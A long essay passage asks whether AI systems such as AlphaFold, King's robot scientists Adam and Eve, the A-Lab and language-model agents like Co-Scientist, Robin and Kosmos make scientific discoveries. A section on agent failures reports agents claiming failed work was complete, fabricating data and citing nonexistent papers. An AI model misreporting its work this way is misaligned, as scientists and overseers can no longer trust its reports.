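AlphaFold predicts the final shape of a protein, but it does not describe how the chain gets there, in what order the parts fold, or why some proteins need help from others to fold at all. The chemistry committee treats the folding process as a separate subject. Rothman compares AlphaFold to Kepler, whose laws predicted where a planet would be before Newton explained why.

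The committee guesses that the predictions are so good because the network has probably learned an approximate energy landscape, meaning which distances between atoms are favourable, since there are far too many possible shapes for it to have seen them all. If that is right, AlphaFold contains physics that researchers had spent decades trying to write down, which is the best argument I can think of for calling it a discoverer.

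Proteins that switch between two stable shapes are a good test of that guess, because a complete energy landscape would have a low point for each shape. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (2026) describes about 300,000 structures generated with AlphaFold-based methods for 92 such proteins. The methods succeeded only 35 percent of the time, even though both shapes of each protein were in the training data. For proteins whose alternative shape was not in the training data, the success rate was one in seven. In some cases AlphaFold 2 also predicted a structure that contradicted strong signals in the alignment, which suggests that it had memorised the structure. Jumper and colleagues wrote in 2021 that AlphaFold is trained to predict the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank. The network may have learned something about energy,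 but it does not seem to have learned the whole landscape.

Jumper has answered a different charge, that AlphaFold can only reproduce shapes it has already seen. At the Lindau meeting of Nobel laureates in the summer of 2026, he said that people had expected it to fail on "novel folds", but that in tests it predicted these about as accurately as other proteins (Mihai, 2026, *AI Is Changing Science*). The 2021 results support him. On 3,144 recent protein chains with no close relative in the training set, the median error was 1.46 ångströms. His reply is compatible with the fold-switching results, since a network can be good at finding one stable shape for an unfamiliar protein but bad at finding a second shape for a familiar one. But the novel folds in these tests were new only to AlphaFold, because experimenters had to measure them before the predictions could be checked.

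### Whether AlphaFold "already won"

The chemistry committee's background paper says that one can view AlphaFold 2 as "the first real scientific breakthrough of artificial intelligence", which seems to favour the claim, but the same sentence calls the program an ingenious piece of engineering by Jumper, Hassabis and their coworkers. In *A new kind of science*, the physicists Hansen and Succi (2026) describe the chemistry prize as a direct homage to AI, especially in the case of the DeepMind winners. That is a fair reading if "AI" means a field of research, but it doesn't follow that the committee judged the program to be a scientist.

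Heiner Linke, who chairs the committee, said at Lindau that AlphaFold met the standard because the team had published it so that others could inspect and reproduce it, the training data came from a public archive that scientists curate, and anyone could check the predictions. These are reasons to trust the result, and they would apply equally to a program with no autonomy.

Baker's half of the prize is also a problem for the claim that AlphaFold won a Nobel. Rosetta searched through sequences and shapes and produced a protein that does not exist in nature. If AlphaFold won the half shared by its two makers, then Rosetta won Baker's half, but hardly anyone says so.

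Nobel committees have long rewarded the makers of instruments and methods. Godfrey Hounsfield and Allan Cormack won the 1979 medicine prize for the CT scanner, and Ernst Ruska shared the 1986 physics prize for his work on the electron microscope. Committees have also rewarded computational work. John Pople shared the 1998 chemistry prize for methods of calculating the properties of molecules, which chemists used largely through his program Gaussian, and Michael Levitt shared the 2013 chemistry prize for computer models of complex chemical systems.

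People who use a tool to make a discovery can win a prize of their own. Wilhelm Röntgen received the first physics prize, in 1901, for discovering X-rays, and in 1962 John Kendrew and Max Perutz shared the chemistry prize for using X-rays to work out protein structures. A biologist who used AlphaFold to discover the cause of a disease could presumably win in the same way. Neural networks have already served as such a tool, since they helped physicists analyse the Higgs data. The 2013 physics prize went to François Englert and Peter Higgs, who had predicted the particle's existence.

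The comparison with instruments is imperfect. The designers of the electron microscope understood how it works, whereas DeepMind knows every part of AlphaFold and still cannot fully explain how it arrives at a structure. AlphaFold also infers hidden facts from indirect evidence, which looks like a scientist's work. Nello Cristianini, a professor of AI at the University of Bath, points out that people found both the malaria drug artemisinin and the early antibacterial drug prontosil by systematic screening, and that both discoveries led to Nobel Prizes. If a machine did everything those researchers did, a dull method would be a poor reason to refuse it credit. But AlphaFold did much less. It never decided which disease mattered or followed up a surprising result, and it had no way of finding out that it was wrong.

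### What would have had to be different

The smallest change would be for an AI to design the program. Suppose researchers had given an AI agent the Protein Data Bank and asked for a program that scores 90 at CASP, and the agent had come up with the triangle updates and the free-floating backbone pieces, run its own tests, and kept going through a year of bad results. People would still have chosen the problem and supplied the data and the test, which would put the agent at about level 3. But the agent would have come up with the decisive ideas, and the prize citation, "for protein structure prediction", would have described its work. AlphaEvolve did something similar on a much smaller scale when it rewrote the search program for matrix multiplication. Outsiders would need a log showing where the ideas came from to tell such a case from the real one, because the finished program would look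 the same.

A machine could also have earned the credit by explaining how proteins fold. It would have had to find a principle in the data that people could state and use, then derive from it a prediction that existing theories don't make, such as which unstudied proteins have a second stable shape. If experiments contradicted the prediction, it would have had to revise the principle. AlphaFold can't do any of this, and a more accurate version would be no closer to doing it.

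The remaining possibility is that an AI, rather than a biologist, makes a discovery using AlphaFold. The AI would pick a protein, identify a possible cause of a disease from the protein's predicted shape, and test the idea, which would require a laboratory that the AI could run.

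## Robots that choose and run their own experiments

AlphaFold couldn't run experiments, and for decades no other program that did scientific work could either. Stanford's DENDRAL relied on measurements that chemists had already made, and a later version, Meta-DENDRAL, learned its rules for interpreting such measurements from examples. BACON, by Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and colleagues, searched tables of numbers for ratios, products or differences that stayed constant. Given each planet's distance from the Sun and the length of its year, a program of this kind can find Kepler's third law, that the cube of the distance divided by the square of the year is the same for every planet. People still had to supply the data. King credits Jan Żytkow and colleagues with being the first to let an AI system control laboratory equipment directly, in 1990. From then on a program could, in principle,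 collect the data it needed to decide between two explanations.

### A robot that studied yeast

In 2004 King's group, then in Aberystwyth, introduced a "robot scientist" in *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist*. The robot worked on baker's yeast, which has about 6,000 genes. Biologists can get strains that each lack a single gene, and the nutrients a strain needs to grow can show what its missing gene did. *Refining Metabolic Network Models in the Robot Scientist Project* (Craven, 2009) gives an example. A strain without the gene YPR060C does not grow on a basic medium. Adding chorismate doesn't help, but adding prephenate, which yeast makes from chorismate, does. So the missing gene presumably codes for the enzyme that turns chorismate into prephenate.

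The group modeled one well-understood part of yeast's chemistry, the production of three amino acids, as a program in the logic language Prolog. In this model, a cell grows if some chain of reactions leads from its nutrients to all three amino acids. The group left out which gene belongs to which reaction, and the system had to work that out by experiment.

The Robot Scientist used two kinds of inference, which *The Robot Scientist Project* (King, Young and colleagues, 2005) illustrates with the amino acid tryptophan. Any cell that grows can make tryptophan, so a cell that can't make it won't grow. This is deduction, which is always valid. Abduction starts with a cell that isn't growing and infers that perhaps it can't make tryptophan. This is only a hypothesis, because the cell may be failing to grow for some other reason, but the program can then deduce from the model what an experiment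 should show if the hypothesis is true.

### Choosing the next experiment

The robot could feed each of eight strains any one or two of nine nutrients, which makes 360 possible experiments. According to Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments*, running them all would take more than 180 days. The most expensive nutrient also cost more than 900 times as much as the cheapest. The system therefore had to weigh the cost of each experiment against the uncertainty it would remove.

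The rule it used comes from earlier work by Bryant, Muggleton and colleagues, in *Combining Inductive Logic Programming, Active Learning and Robotics*. Each hypothesis has a probability, which rises with the number of results it explains and falls with its length and the number of results it gets wrong. Ideally, the program would consider every possible sequence of experiments and choose the one with the lowest expected total cost. Nobody knows a method that does this quickly in every case, so the program estimates a score for each candidate experiment t:

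score(t) = Cₜ + C̄ × [p(t) × J₊ + (1 − p(t)) × J₋]

Here Cₜ is the price of the experiment and C̄ is the average price of the other available experiments. p(t) is the probability of a positive result, which is the sum of the probabilities of all the hypotheses that predict one. J₊ and J₋ are estimates of how many more experiments the robot will need to narrow the hypotheses to one after a positive or a negative result. The program runs the experiment with the lowest score.

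The estimate J uses an idea from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. A yes-or-no experiment can at best halve the possibilities, so singling out a hypothesis with probability 1/8 takes three experiments, because log₂ 8 = 3. J is the average of this number over the remaining hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities: J = Σ p(h) × ⌈−log₂ p(h)⌉. The brackets mean rounding up, because the number of experiments must be whole.

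Suppose four hypotheses are equally likely, which is 2 bits of uncertainty in Shannon's measure. An experiment that splits them two and two always leaves two hypotheses, or 1 bit. An experiment that splits them one and three leaves one hypothesis a quarter of the time and three hypotheses, or log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, the rest of the time. The average uncertainty left is 0.75 × 1.58 ≈ 1.19 bits, so the even split is more informative.

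The robot's rule rounds up, so it counts one further experiment after the even split and 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 after the uneven one. Suppose the other experiments cost £20 on average. If the even split costs £15 and the uneven one £10, their scores are 15 + 20 = 35 and 10 + 30 = 40. The robot chooses the lower score, so it runs the better experiment even though it costs more. If the even split needs a nutrient that costs £35, its score rises to 55 and the robot chooses the uneven one.

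In real experiments, this strategy cost a third as much as always choosing the cheapest experiment and a hundredth as much as choosing at random. The group also gave the task to nine graduate computer scientists and biologists. The best of them needed about as many rounds as the robot to reach the same accuracy.

All this was a test with known answers. The robot wasn't fully automatic, since a technician moved the yeast plates in and out of the incubators when the machine signaled. The rule also treats each result as reliable, but King and colleagues estimated the noise in the growth readings at about 25 percent, mostly from contamination.

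### What Adam found

Adam, which the group had running by the end of 2005, automated the technician's part in the experiments and looked for genes that nobody had identified. It repeated the 2004 test by itself, with slightly better results, and Sverchkov and Craven (2017), in *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design*, describe the cost rule as Adam's. For the new genes, however, the *Supporting Online Material* to Adam's 2009 results describes a simpler way of choosing experiments. Several genes can code for the same enzyme, so Adam's new hypotheses did not exclude one another, and it could test each one separately.

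Adam started from a logical model of nearly all of yeast's known metabolism, with about 1,200 genes. It looked for reactions that yeast must carry out but whose genes were unknown, and kept those that ought to affect growth. It then looked up genes that code for the same kind of enzyme in other organisms, searched yeast's genes for similar sequences, and proposed the best matches. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) gives an example of a hypothesis in Adam's notation, encodesORFtoEC('YBR166C', '1.1.1.25'), which means that the gene YBR166C codes for the enzyme numbered 1.1.1.25. From this hypothesis, Adam used the model to deduce which nutrients should change the growth of a strain without that gene.

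Researchers had already found most of the genes whose loss stops yeast growing, so Adam had to detect small differences in growth. It grew the normal and the altered strain with and without the nutrient, 24 times each, on plates laid out so that a warm corner or a dry edge would not favour one strain. It measured the density of the yeast at least every half hour, and a statistical program determined whether the nutrient affected the two strains differently. Adam made 6.6 million measurements over the whole study.

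Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes, and its statistics supported 18 of them. King's group later found good published evidence for five of the 18, which Adam had treated as new because its database was incomplete. Adam's tests also failed to support a correct hypothesis about a sixth known gene. Another of the 18 looks like a mistake, which leaves the 12 new findings for which Adam is known.

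The group checked one enzyme by hand. Biochemists had studied it since the 1950s because fungi need it to make the amino acid lysine and animals don't, which makes it a possible target for antifungal drugs. They still weren't sure which genes code for it. Adam's database held only one gene for the enzyme, from the rat, and Adam found three similar genes in yeast. Its growth experiments supported all three. King's colleagues purified the three proteins and showed in a test tube that each one does the enzyme's job. They also bred strains that lacked two of the genes. Losing one of these pairs killed the yeast, as expected if the genes can stand in for each other.

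One of the three genes was already in the literature, so people had directly tested two of the 12 new findings when the results came out. The other ten rested on Adam's growth curves, which are indirect evidence, as the apparent mistake shows. Adam concluded that the gene BCY1 codes for the enzyme glutaminase, and all 11 nutrients it tried changed the growth of the altered strain as predicted. But biologists know that BCY1 helps regulate other enzymes, which may be enough to explain the growth. Adam's model did not include regulation, so the robot could not test this explanation, and more experiments of the same kind would only have added support for the apparently wrong one.

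A biologist with the same databases could have found the candidates by the same sequence search, but probably would not have run thousands of growth curves to look for slight effects in genes that overlap in function. That may be why these genes had gone unidentified.

### From testing hypotheses to finding drugs

Eve, the next robot, worked on the early stages of drug discovery. The usual way to find a drug is to test every compound in a large library, re-test those that seem to work, learn which molecular features are common among the ones that work, and then make and test similar molecules. *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs* (Williams, Bilsland and colleagues, 2015) describes how Eve combined these steps.

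Biologists prepared the test by replacing the yeast gene for an essential enzyme, DHFR, with the version from a malaria parasite in some strains and the human version in another. Each strain glows in its own colour, so Eve could grow them together in one tiny well, add a compound and see which strains grew more slowly. A promising compound slows the strains with the parasite gene but not the one with the human gene. Each test took about a month of one person's work and $15,000 to develop.

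Eve began by testing a random part of its library. It then fitted a formula that predicts a compound's effect from the pattern of atoms and bonds in the molecule, and used the formula to choose which compounds to test next. It gave priority to compounds with a high predicted effect or a very uncertain prediction. Suppose the formula predicts an effect of 60 for one compound, give or take 5, and 50 for another, give or take 25. Adding the margin to the prediction, as rules of this kind commonly do, gives 65 and 75, so the robot tests the second compound. Its likely effect is smaller, but it could turn out much better, and the result will improve the formula more.

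Eve's rule is therefore meant to find good compounds, whereas the rule in the yeast experiments was meant to find the true hypothesis. The earlier robot stopped when only one hypothesis was left. Eve's formula was a kind of hypothesis, but it didn't have to be true as long as it pointed to the right part of the library.

To see whether choosing compounds was worthwhile, Williams and colleagues recorded Eve's results for a library of 14,400 compounds and simulated thousands of rounds of selection on that data. They added up the savings from untested compounds, then subtracted the value of missed drugs and the cost of extra rounds. By this measure, the best policy was to stop after testing a third to a half of the library. The savings grow with the size of the library, and companies screen millions of compounds. In the laboratory, the robot ran only three rounds of 96 chosen compounds.

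Eve made its most reported discovery by testing a library of about 1,600 approved drugs one after another, because Williams and colleagues thought the library too small for intelligent selection. It found that the anti-cancer compound TNP-470 blocks the DHFR enzyme of the malaria parasite *Plasmodium vivax* at a thousandth of the concentration that the human enzyme tolerates. Other researchers had already shown that TNP-470 slows a related malaria parasite, in mice and in the test tube, by acting on another enzyme. DHFR was a new target for the compound, and a useful one because a parasite would have to change both enzymes at once to become resistant. *Automating the practice of science* ranks a different result higher, namely that triclosan, an antimicrobial used in toothpaste, may help against malaria.

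### Self-driving laboratories

King considers the robot Adam the forerunner of the AI scientist because it reasoned about explicit hypotheses, and Eve the forerunner of the self-driving laboratory, a name that chemists and materials scientists adopted only later.

Eve's approach has spread much further than Adam's. A laboratory can copy it with a robot that measures the number to be improved, such as the yield of a reaction or the efficiency of a solar cell. The robot learns its formula from its own results. Before Adam could begin, people had to write out in logic nearly everything known about yeast's metabolism, and a group working on another organism would have had to write a new model. Adam's kind of question also gets harder for a machine to answer as the subject grows. The purely logical method of forming hypotheses that worked for a handful of reactions in 2004 was too slow for the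 whole metabolism, so Adam used sequence searches.

An optimiser can find the best recipe within the range it searches, but it isn't designed to explain why the recipe works.

### The A-Lab

The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, makes inorganic powders such as oxides and phosphates. Computers can predict thousands of crystals that ought to be stable, far more than chemists can try to make, and the A-Lab was meant to close that gap. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that the lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days of continuous work.

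The targets came from calculations by the Materials Project, a public database, checked against a similar database from Google DeepMind. For each target, a program trained on published recipes looked for similar known materials and proposed up to five sets of ingredients, and another program proposed a temperature. Robots then weighed and mixed the powders, heated them in one of four furnaces, ground up the product and recorded how it scattered X-rays. The scattering pattern depends on the spacing of atoms in a crystal, so software could use it to estimate which compounds were in the powder and in what proportions. The A-Lab counted a success if the target made up more than half of the product.

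When a recipe failed, the A-Lab used its results to choose another. Powders tend to react two at a time, and a mixture can get stuck if an early reaction uses up most of the available energy. With one calcium iron phosphate, two of the compounds that formed along the way left only 8 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom to drive the final step. The A-Lab found ingredients that formed a different intermediate compound, which left 77 thousandths, and the yield rose by about 70 percent. It also recorded every reaction it observed between two compounds, so it could skip recipes that would get stuck in the same way. That could remove up to 80 percent of the possible experiments.

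Of the 41 successes, 35 came from the recipes based on published work and six from the loop. Only 37 percent of the 355 recipes worked, so the robots' ability to keep trying mattered a good deal. But in most cases the deciding step was finding a similar material in the literature, as a chemist would.

### The dispute over what it made

Critics doubted that the A-Lab had discovered anything. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined the claims from the point of view of experimental chemists and concluded that two thirds of the reported successes were probably known compounds in which the atoms are disordered.

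A crystal containing two similar metals can be ordered, with each metal in its own fixed places, or disordered, with the two metals sharing the same places at random. Calculations of stability usually assume an ordered crystal because they need a position for each atom. A material that chemists have known for years in its disordered form can therefore appear in a list of predictions as a new, ordered compound. The two versions often scatter X-rays in nearly the same way and may differ only in a few faint peaks, so software that compares a powder with the predicted pattern can easily report a match even when the powder is the disordered version.

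Szymanski and the rest of the A-Lab team replied in an *Author Correction* (2026). They conceded that readers could misinterpret their claims of novelty, and said they had meant materials new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The title now says "inorganic" instead of "novel" materials. The team also went through the X-ray patterns by hand and found that the platform had been right in 36 of 40 cases, with the other four inconclusive. Reviewers checked this analysis. The team dropped the forty-first compound because it had been in the training data by mistake, so it wasn't new even to the platform. If it is also removed from the list of targets, the A-Lab made 36 of 57, or 63 percent, compared with the 71 percent first published.

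The two sides still seem to disagree about what the A-Lab made, since a compound can hardly match the predicted ordered structure and also be disordered. The critics have won the argument about novelty. The A-Lab remains a good demonstration that robots can make many difficult powders without supervision. The weakness in the original paper's claim of discovery was that the same automated system made the materials and judged whether it had succeeded. It took outside chemists to notice the problem.

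### Language models at the controls

For each of these laboratories, people had to write a model or train a set of programs for one kind of experiment. A language model has general knowledge from its training, and it can read an instrument's manual and write the code to run the instrument. Coscientist, a 2023 system, used language models to search the internet and technical documentation, run code, and design and carry out chemistry experiments with automated laboratory equipment. (Google's Co-Scientist is a different system, which proposes biomedical hypotheses.) Language models have since become a regular component of self-driving laboratories. Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026) list them alongside robotics, computer vision and Bayesian optimisation, the family of methods that includes Eve's selection rule.

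In such a laboratory, the language model can work as an interface that turns a chemist's request into instructions for the machines, while a statistical rule chooses the experiments. This makes the equipment easier to use but no more autonomous. The language model can instead propose the hypotheses, which is a bigger change because the model is not limited to statements that somebody has defined in advance. For example, Adam could not have suggested that BCY1 regulates other enzymes, but a language model that had read the literature on BCY1 probably would have.

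Using a language model to generate hypotheses makes a robot's reasoning harder to check. Adam's group could trace each conclusion through a record of more than 10,000 linked pieces of research to a single reading of a single well. Sparkes and colleagues saw the explicit biases of such machines as an advantage, but a language model's biases are hidden, and its account of its own reasoning may be wrong. King's newer robot, Genesis, still uses a logical model, and its design includes 1,000 small computer-controlled vessels for growing cells. A language model alone would not have solved the A-Lab's problem either, which was interpreting X-ray patterns. A better source of hypotheses makes reliable measurement more important, because there are more claims to check.

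### What people fixed in advance

Adam showed that a machine can go from a hypothesis to a physical experiment and back without anyone choosing the steps, and that some of what it learns this way is new and true. In the 2004 test, a simple rule for choosing experiments did as well as the best of nine graduate scientists. Eve and the A-Lab worked in a similar way with many more compounds and recipes. All three fit level 3 on King's scale because they worked in a closed loop on a question people had set.

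People chose the field as well as the question, and the field limited the kind of answer each robot could produce. Adam could only conclude that a certain gene codes for a certain enzyme, Eve that a compound slows one strain of yeast more than another, and the A-Lab that a powder contains its target material. Any of these findings could matter a great deal if the target were important enough, but people picked the targets. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that people defined the problem and engineered the tests, and that their work after that was manual.

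Equipment also limited the robots. Eleven of the A-Lab's 17 failures involved reactions that were too slow. A chemist would have ground the powder again and heated it for longer or to a higher temperature, but the A-Lab's program did not have these options. When the team did this by hand, they made two more of the targets. Eve could not make new molecules, so it could only choose from those it had in stock.

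The fixed set of hypotheses is the limit that matters most for a prize, because a machine that can consider only certain explanations will fit every result to one of them. The clearest case is BCY1, a well-studied regulatory gene that behaved in 11 tests out of 11 like the gene for an unrelated enzyme, glutaminase. A curious biologist would have wanted to know why, but Adam recorded the result as a confirmation and went on to the next gene. The *Supporting Online Material* notes that the gene might do both jobs, and that yeast with a damaged BCY1 is known to be sensitive to a shortage of ammonium, a product of glutaminase. That may be a coincidence or a small piece of unknown biology.

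## Language-model agents that propose hypotheses and analyse data

Adam could only propose statements of a form that people had written into its model. A machine that draws on the scientific literature can propose a much wider range of hypotheses, and reading alone can sometimes produce a good one. In 1986 Don Swanson linked research on fish oil and blood viscosity with research on Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, although no publication had connected fish oil with the syndrome. King gives this as an early case of a hypothesis hidden in the literature because nobody can read all of it. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) give a later example in *Robin*. By 2010 researchers knew in detail how the cancer drug dabrafenib blocks a protein called BRAF. It took another ten years to find that dabrafenib can protect hearing by blocking the same protein, and the finding came from screening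 large numbers of drugs, not from reasoning about BRAF.

A language model trained on much of the literature might make such connections in any field. Several groups have built on this ability with agents that propose hypotheses, analyse data, or do both.

### From a research goal to a report

Most of these systems follow the same steps. A scientist writes a goal in ordinary language and sometimes supplies data. Some agents find and summarise relevant papers, and others use the summaries to write dozens of competing hypotheses. Further agents criticise and compare the hypotheses and discard the weaker ones. If the system can analyse data, it writes and runs code to test the remaining hypotheses. Finally, the system writes a report. The agents are often the same language model with different instructions and tools.

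Language-model agents can fail at every step of research, and *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) collects many of the measured failures. Early systems sometimes made up data or cited papers that did not exist. Requiring systems to retrieve a paper before citing it has largely solved the citation problem, and an audit of 1,814 references from one 2026 system found no invented ones. Unsupported claims are harder to eliminate, because a language model's hypotheses read well whether or not evidence supports them. In one 2026 study, about half of the models' reasoning traces contained claims that the models never tested, and the models rarely revised their claims when the evidence went against them.

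Criticism from several agents helps less than it would if they erred independently, because similar models make similar mistakes. The nine AI judges on one panel made the same errors so often that together they were worth about two independent votes. If each judge misses a certain flaw three times in ten, nine independent judges would all miss it about once in 50,000 cases, but two would both miss it about once in 11.

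Agents can also overstate what they did in their final reports. On a test of 97 complete scientific workflows, the best systems finished 20. Three quarters of the failed runs in Claude Code, a program for running agents, ended with the agent reporting that the work was complete.

Most of these figures come from models that developers have since replaced, and models are improving quickly. On 70 tasks from real research workflows, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 10 percent, while GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, solved 65 percent. The best-documented systems ran on models older than either, so the same designs would probably make fewer errors with today's models.

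### A tournament of hypotheses

Google's Co-Scientist puts most of its effort into ranking hypotheses. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that ran on Gemini 2.0. One agent writes hypotheses and another reviews them, first quickly and then with a literature search. A ranking agent then runs a tournament, comparing the surviving hypotheses in pairs. Leading hypotheses get a simulated debate over several turns, and weaker ones get a single comparison. Another agent rewrites and combines the winners, and the new versions enter the tournament. A reviewing agent looks for recurring criticisms and adds them to every agent's instructions for the next round, so the system improves during a run without retraining the language model.

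The tournament uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. Each hypothesis starts at 1,200 points. Under the standard formula, a hypothesis rated A beats one rated B with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)), so a 200-point lead gives a 76 percent chance of winning. After a match, points move from the loser to the winner, and more move if the win was unexpected. With a common chess setting, a favourite with a 200-point lead would gain about 8 points for winning, and the underdog would gain about 24.

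Across 203 research goals, the hypotheses that Co-Scientist wrote later in a run had higher ratings than the early ones. But the ratings reflect a language model's preferences and don't directly measure whether a hypothesis is true. Gottweis and colleagues also asked biomedical experts to rank the output of Co-Scientist and three ordinary language models on 11 problems, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36. Random ranking would give each system an average of 2.5, so this is weak evidence, and Gottweis and colleagues say the comparison was too small for reliable conclusions.

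Laboratory tests are more informative. The team asked Co-Scientist for existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer. Oncologists chose five of its 30 top-ranked suggestions, three of which slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in the laboratory. The team then asked for drugs that nobody had tried against this cancer, even in preliminary work, and gave the system no expert feedback. Experts picked three from that list, and one, a compound called KIRA6, worked in the laboratory.

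KIRA6 halved the growth of one line of leukaemia cells at a concentration of 10 nanomolar. The non-cancerous control cells needed 180 nanomolar, and Gottweis and colleagues point to this 18-fold gap as a possible opening for treatment. The other three leukaemia lines needed 144, 870 and 1,750 nanomolar. The first of these is only slightly below the concentration for the non-cancerous cells, and in the other two lines, a dose high enough to slow the cancer would do more harm to the non-cancerous cells.

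Co-Scientist's reasoning about binimetinib, one of the first five drugs, shows how easily a plausible argument can mislead. An earlier clinical trial had found that binimetinib did little for leukaemia patients who had already been through many treatments, so Co-Scientist proposed giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead. In a separate analysis, however, it suggested that the drug was best suited to frail, heavily treated patients, because binimetinib does not interact badly with the antifungal medicines that many of them take. Both arguments are plausible, but they favour opposite groups, and the second group resembles the patients in the disappointing trial.

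The cleanest test of Co-Scientist came from microbiology. Some stretches of DNA spread between bacteria in virus-like shells, carrying genes for antibiotic resistance. José Penadés, Tiago Costa and colleagues had worked out in the laboratory, but not yet published, how one family of these elements got into so many different species. The shells attach to tails from many different bacterial viruses, and the tail determines which bacteria they can enter. The researchers gave Co-Scientist the question with minimal background, and two days later its top-ranked hypothesis matched their explanation.

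This is good evidence that the system can find a correct explanation that nobody has published. It is weaker evidence that the system could make the whole discovery, because the researchers gave it a question they already knew had an interesting answer. Choosing that question from all the puzzles in bacterial genetics was part of their achievement.

Co-Scientist relies on open-access papers, and since scientists seldom publish failed experiments, it may propose ideas that others have already tried without success. It also does not analyse laboratory data, so people have to report experimental results back to it.

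### Robin and the eye drug

Robin, from the San Francisco non-profit FutureHouse, coordinates two literature agents, Crow and Falcon, and a data-analysis agent, Finch. A user gives Robin the name of a disease.

Robin's main demonstration was on dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness with few treatments. Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms that might cause the damage, each with a laboratory test. A language model compared these in pairs, and the top choice involved the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells at the back of the eye that swallows and digests debris. The cells do this less well with age, and especially in people with the disease. Robin proposed looking for drugs that make them swallow more. After reviewing about 400 more papers, it suggested and ranked 30 existing drugs.

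People tested the top five and uploaded the measurements, and Finch found that the compound Y-27632 worked. Robin then suggested measuring which genes the compound switches on. People ran that experiment too, and Finch reported a threefold rise in the activity of ABCA1, a gene for a protein that pumps fats out of cells. In a second round, Robin proposed more drugs and people tested ten. The best was ripasudil, a glaucoma drug already used in Japan that acts on the same target as Y-27632.

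FutureHouse's announcement, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025), states that people carried out the physical experiments but that "the intellectual framework was entirely AI-driven". That is broadly fair, though people did a little more than the physical work. They replaced the fluorescent eye-cell fragments that Robin proposed with beads that were easier to get. They also told Finch which kind of analysis to do, and Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that Finch depends heavily on instructions from experts in the field. A person also decides when to stop the cycle. The number of drugs tested in the first round is unclear from the published accounts, since Ghareeb and colleagues list five and the announcement gives ten.

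In Finch's analysis, ripasudil increased the cells' swallowing 7.5-fold, but when people analysed the same data, they found a 1.75-fold increase. The measurement records light from thousands of particles, and analysts must draw boundaries to decide which ones are single living cells. People draw these boundaries differently, and Finch's results can also vary between runs on the same data because a language model's output is partly random. Robin can therefore run ten separate analyses and look for a consensus, though the consensus can still be wrong if most of the runs make the same mistake.

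Robin's idea came from combining published findings, as Swanson's discoveries did. One of the papers Robin found had already shown that Y-27632 helps poorly performing retinal cells swallow more, and other researchers had suggested drugs of this class for a different form of macular degeneration. Robin connected these findings and applied them to the dry form, which apparently nobody had done. A specialist could have made the connection in an afternoon, but the ten-year delay with dabrafenib suggests that specialists might not have made it soon.

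The version published in Nature in May 2026 adds tests in retinal cells from human donors and a less obvious proposal. Robin suggested that an experimental compound, KL001, could make the cells swallow more by altering their daily rhythm, and Rodriques and colleagues know of no earlier proposal of this mechanism. Neither compound has been shown to help patients, and Nature Asia's *AI research assistants that may accelerate scientific discovery* (2026) notes that the proposed treatments still need preclinical and clinical tests.

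Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) described the hypotheses from Robin and Co-Scientist as "largely straightforward", such as that a particular drug will work for a particular disease. That is true of the drug results, but the bacterial explanation is more interesting because it describes a mechanism.

### Twelve hours with a data set

Kosmos, from FutureHouse's spin-off Edison Scientific, is for questions that existing data can answer. A scientist provides an objective and a data set, and the system works alone for up to 12 hours. In each cycle it launches up to ten tasks that analyse the data or search the literature. It summarises each result in a shared, structured record, which Edison calls a world model, and uses that record to choose the next tasks. This keeps about 200 agent runs working towards the same objective. In *Kosmos*,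 Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report that an average run of the system reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code. Every statement in the final report links to a paper or to the code that produced it, which gives outsiders much of what they need to check a claim.

Mitchener and colleagues tested the accuracy of Kosmos by taking 102 statements from three of its reports and asking scientists to judge each one without seeing the code or papers behind it. The scientists judged 79.4 percent of the statements accurate. The rate was 85.5 percent (47 of 55) for statements about data analysis and 82.1 percent (23 of 28) for statements about the literature, but 57.9 percent (11 of 19) for statements that interpreted the two together. With only 19 interpretations, the true rate for them could be anywhere from about a third to four fifths. Still, the low rate matters because a discovery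 would appear in the interpretations.

Edison also estimated that a run replaces about 700 hours, or four months, of human work, assuming 15 minutes for each of 1,500 papers and two hours for each of 166 analyses. Seven academic groups who used Kosmos estimated about six months on average. Edison's figure measures activity more than results, since few experts would read 1,500 papers to answer one question.

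Mitchener and colleagues present seven discoveries by Kosmos, three of which reproduce findings that people had already made. In one, researchers knew that cooling had protected a group of mouse brains and asked Kosmos which chemical changes might explain it. Kosmos found a shift toward recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA, as an unpublished study had concluded from the same data. In another, it identified humidity during heating as the main factor in the quality of a type of solar cell. In the third, it found a common statistical pattern in the wiring of nerve cells from five species. The third result was already online, so the team repeated the run with models trained before it appeared and got the same main findings.

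The other four are supposed to be new contributions, though they vary widely in how new they are. One is evidence from human genetics that higher blood levels of a protein called SOD2 may reduce scarring of the heart. Another research group had reached the same conclusion from the same data in work it had not yet published, and people had told Kosmos which statistical packages to use. Each analysis flagged 32 proteins, and 31 of them were the same. The second contribution concerns a genetic variant that protects against type 2 diabetes, possibly by changing the activity of a gene called SSR1. The third is a new method of analysis, and the fourth is a mechanism of ageing in nerve cells that Mitchener and colleagues consider clinically relevant and previously unknown.

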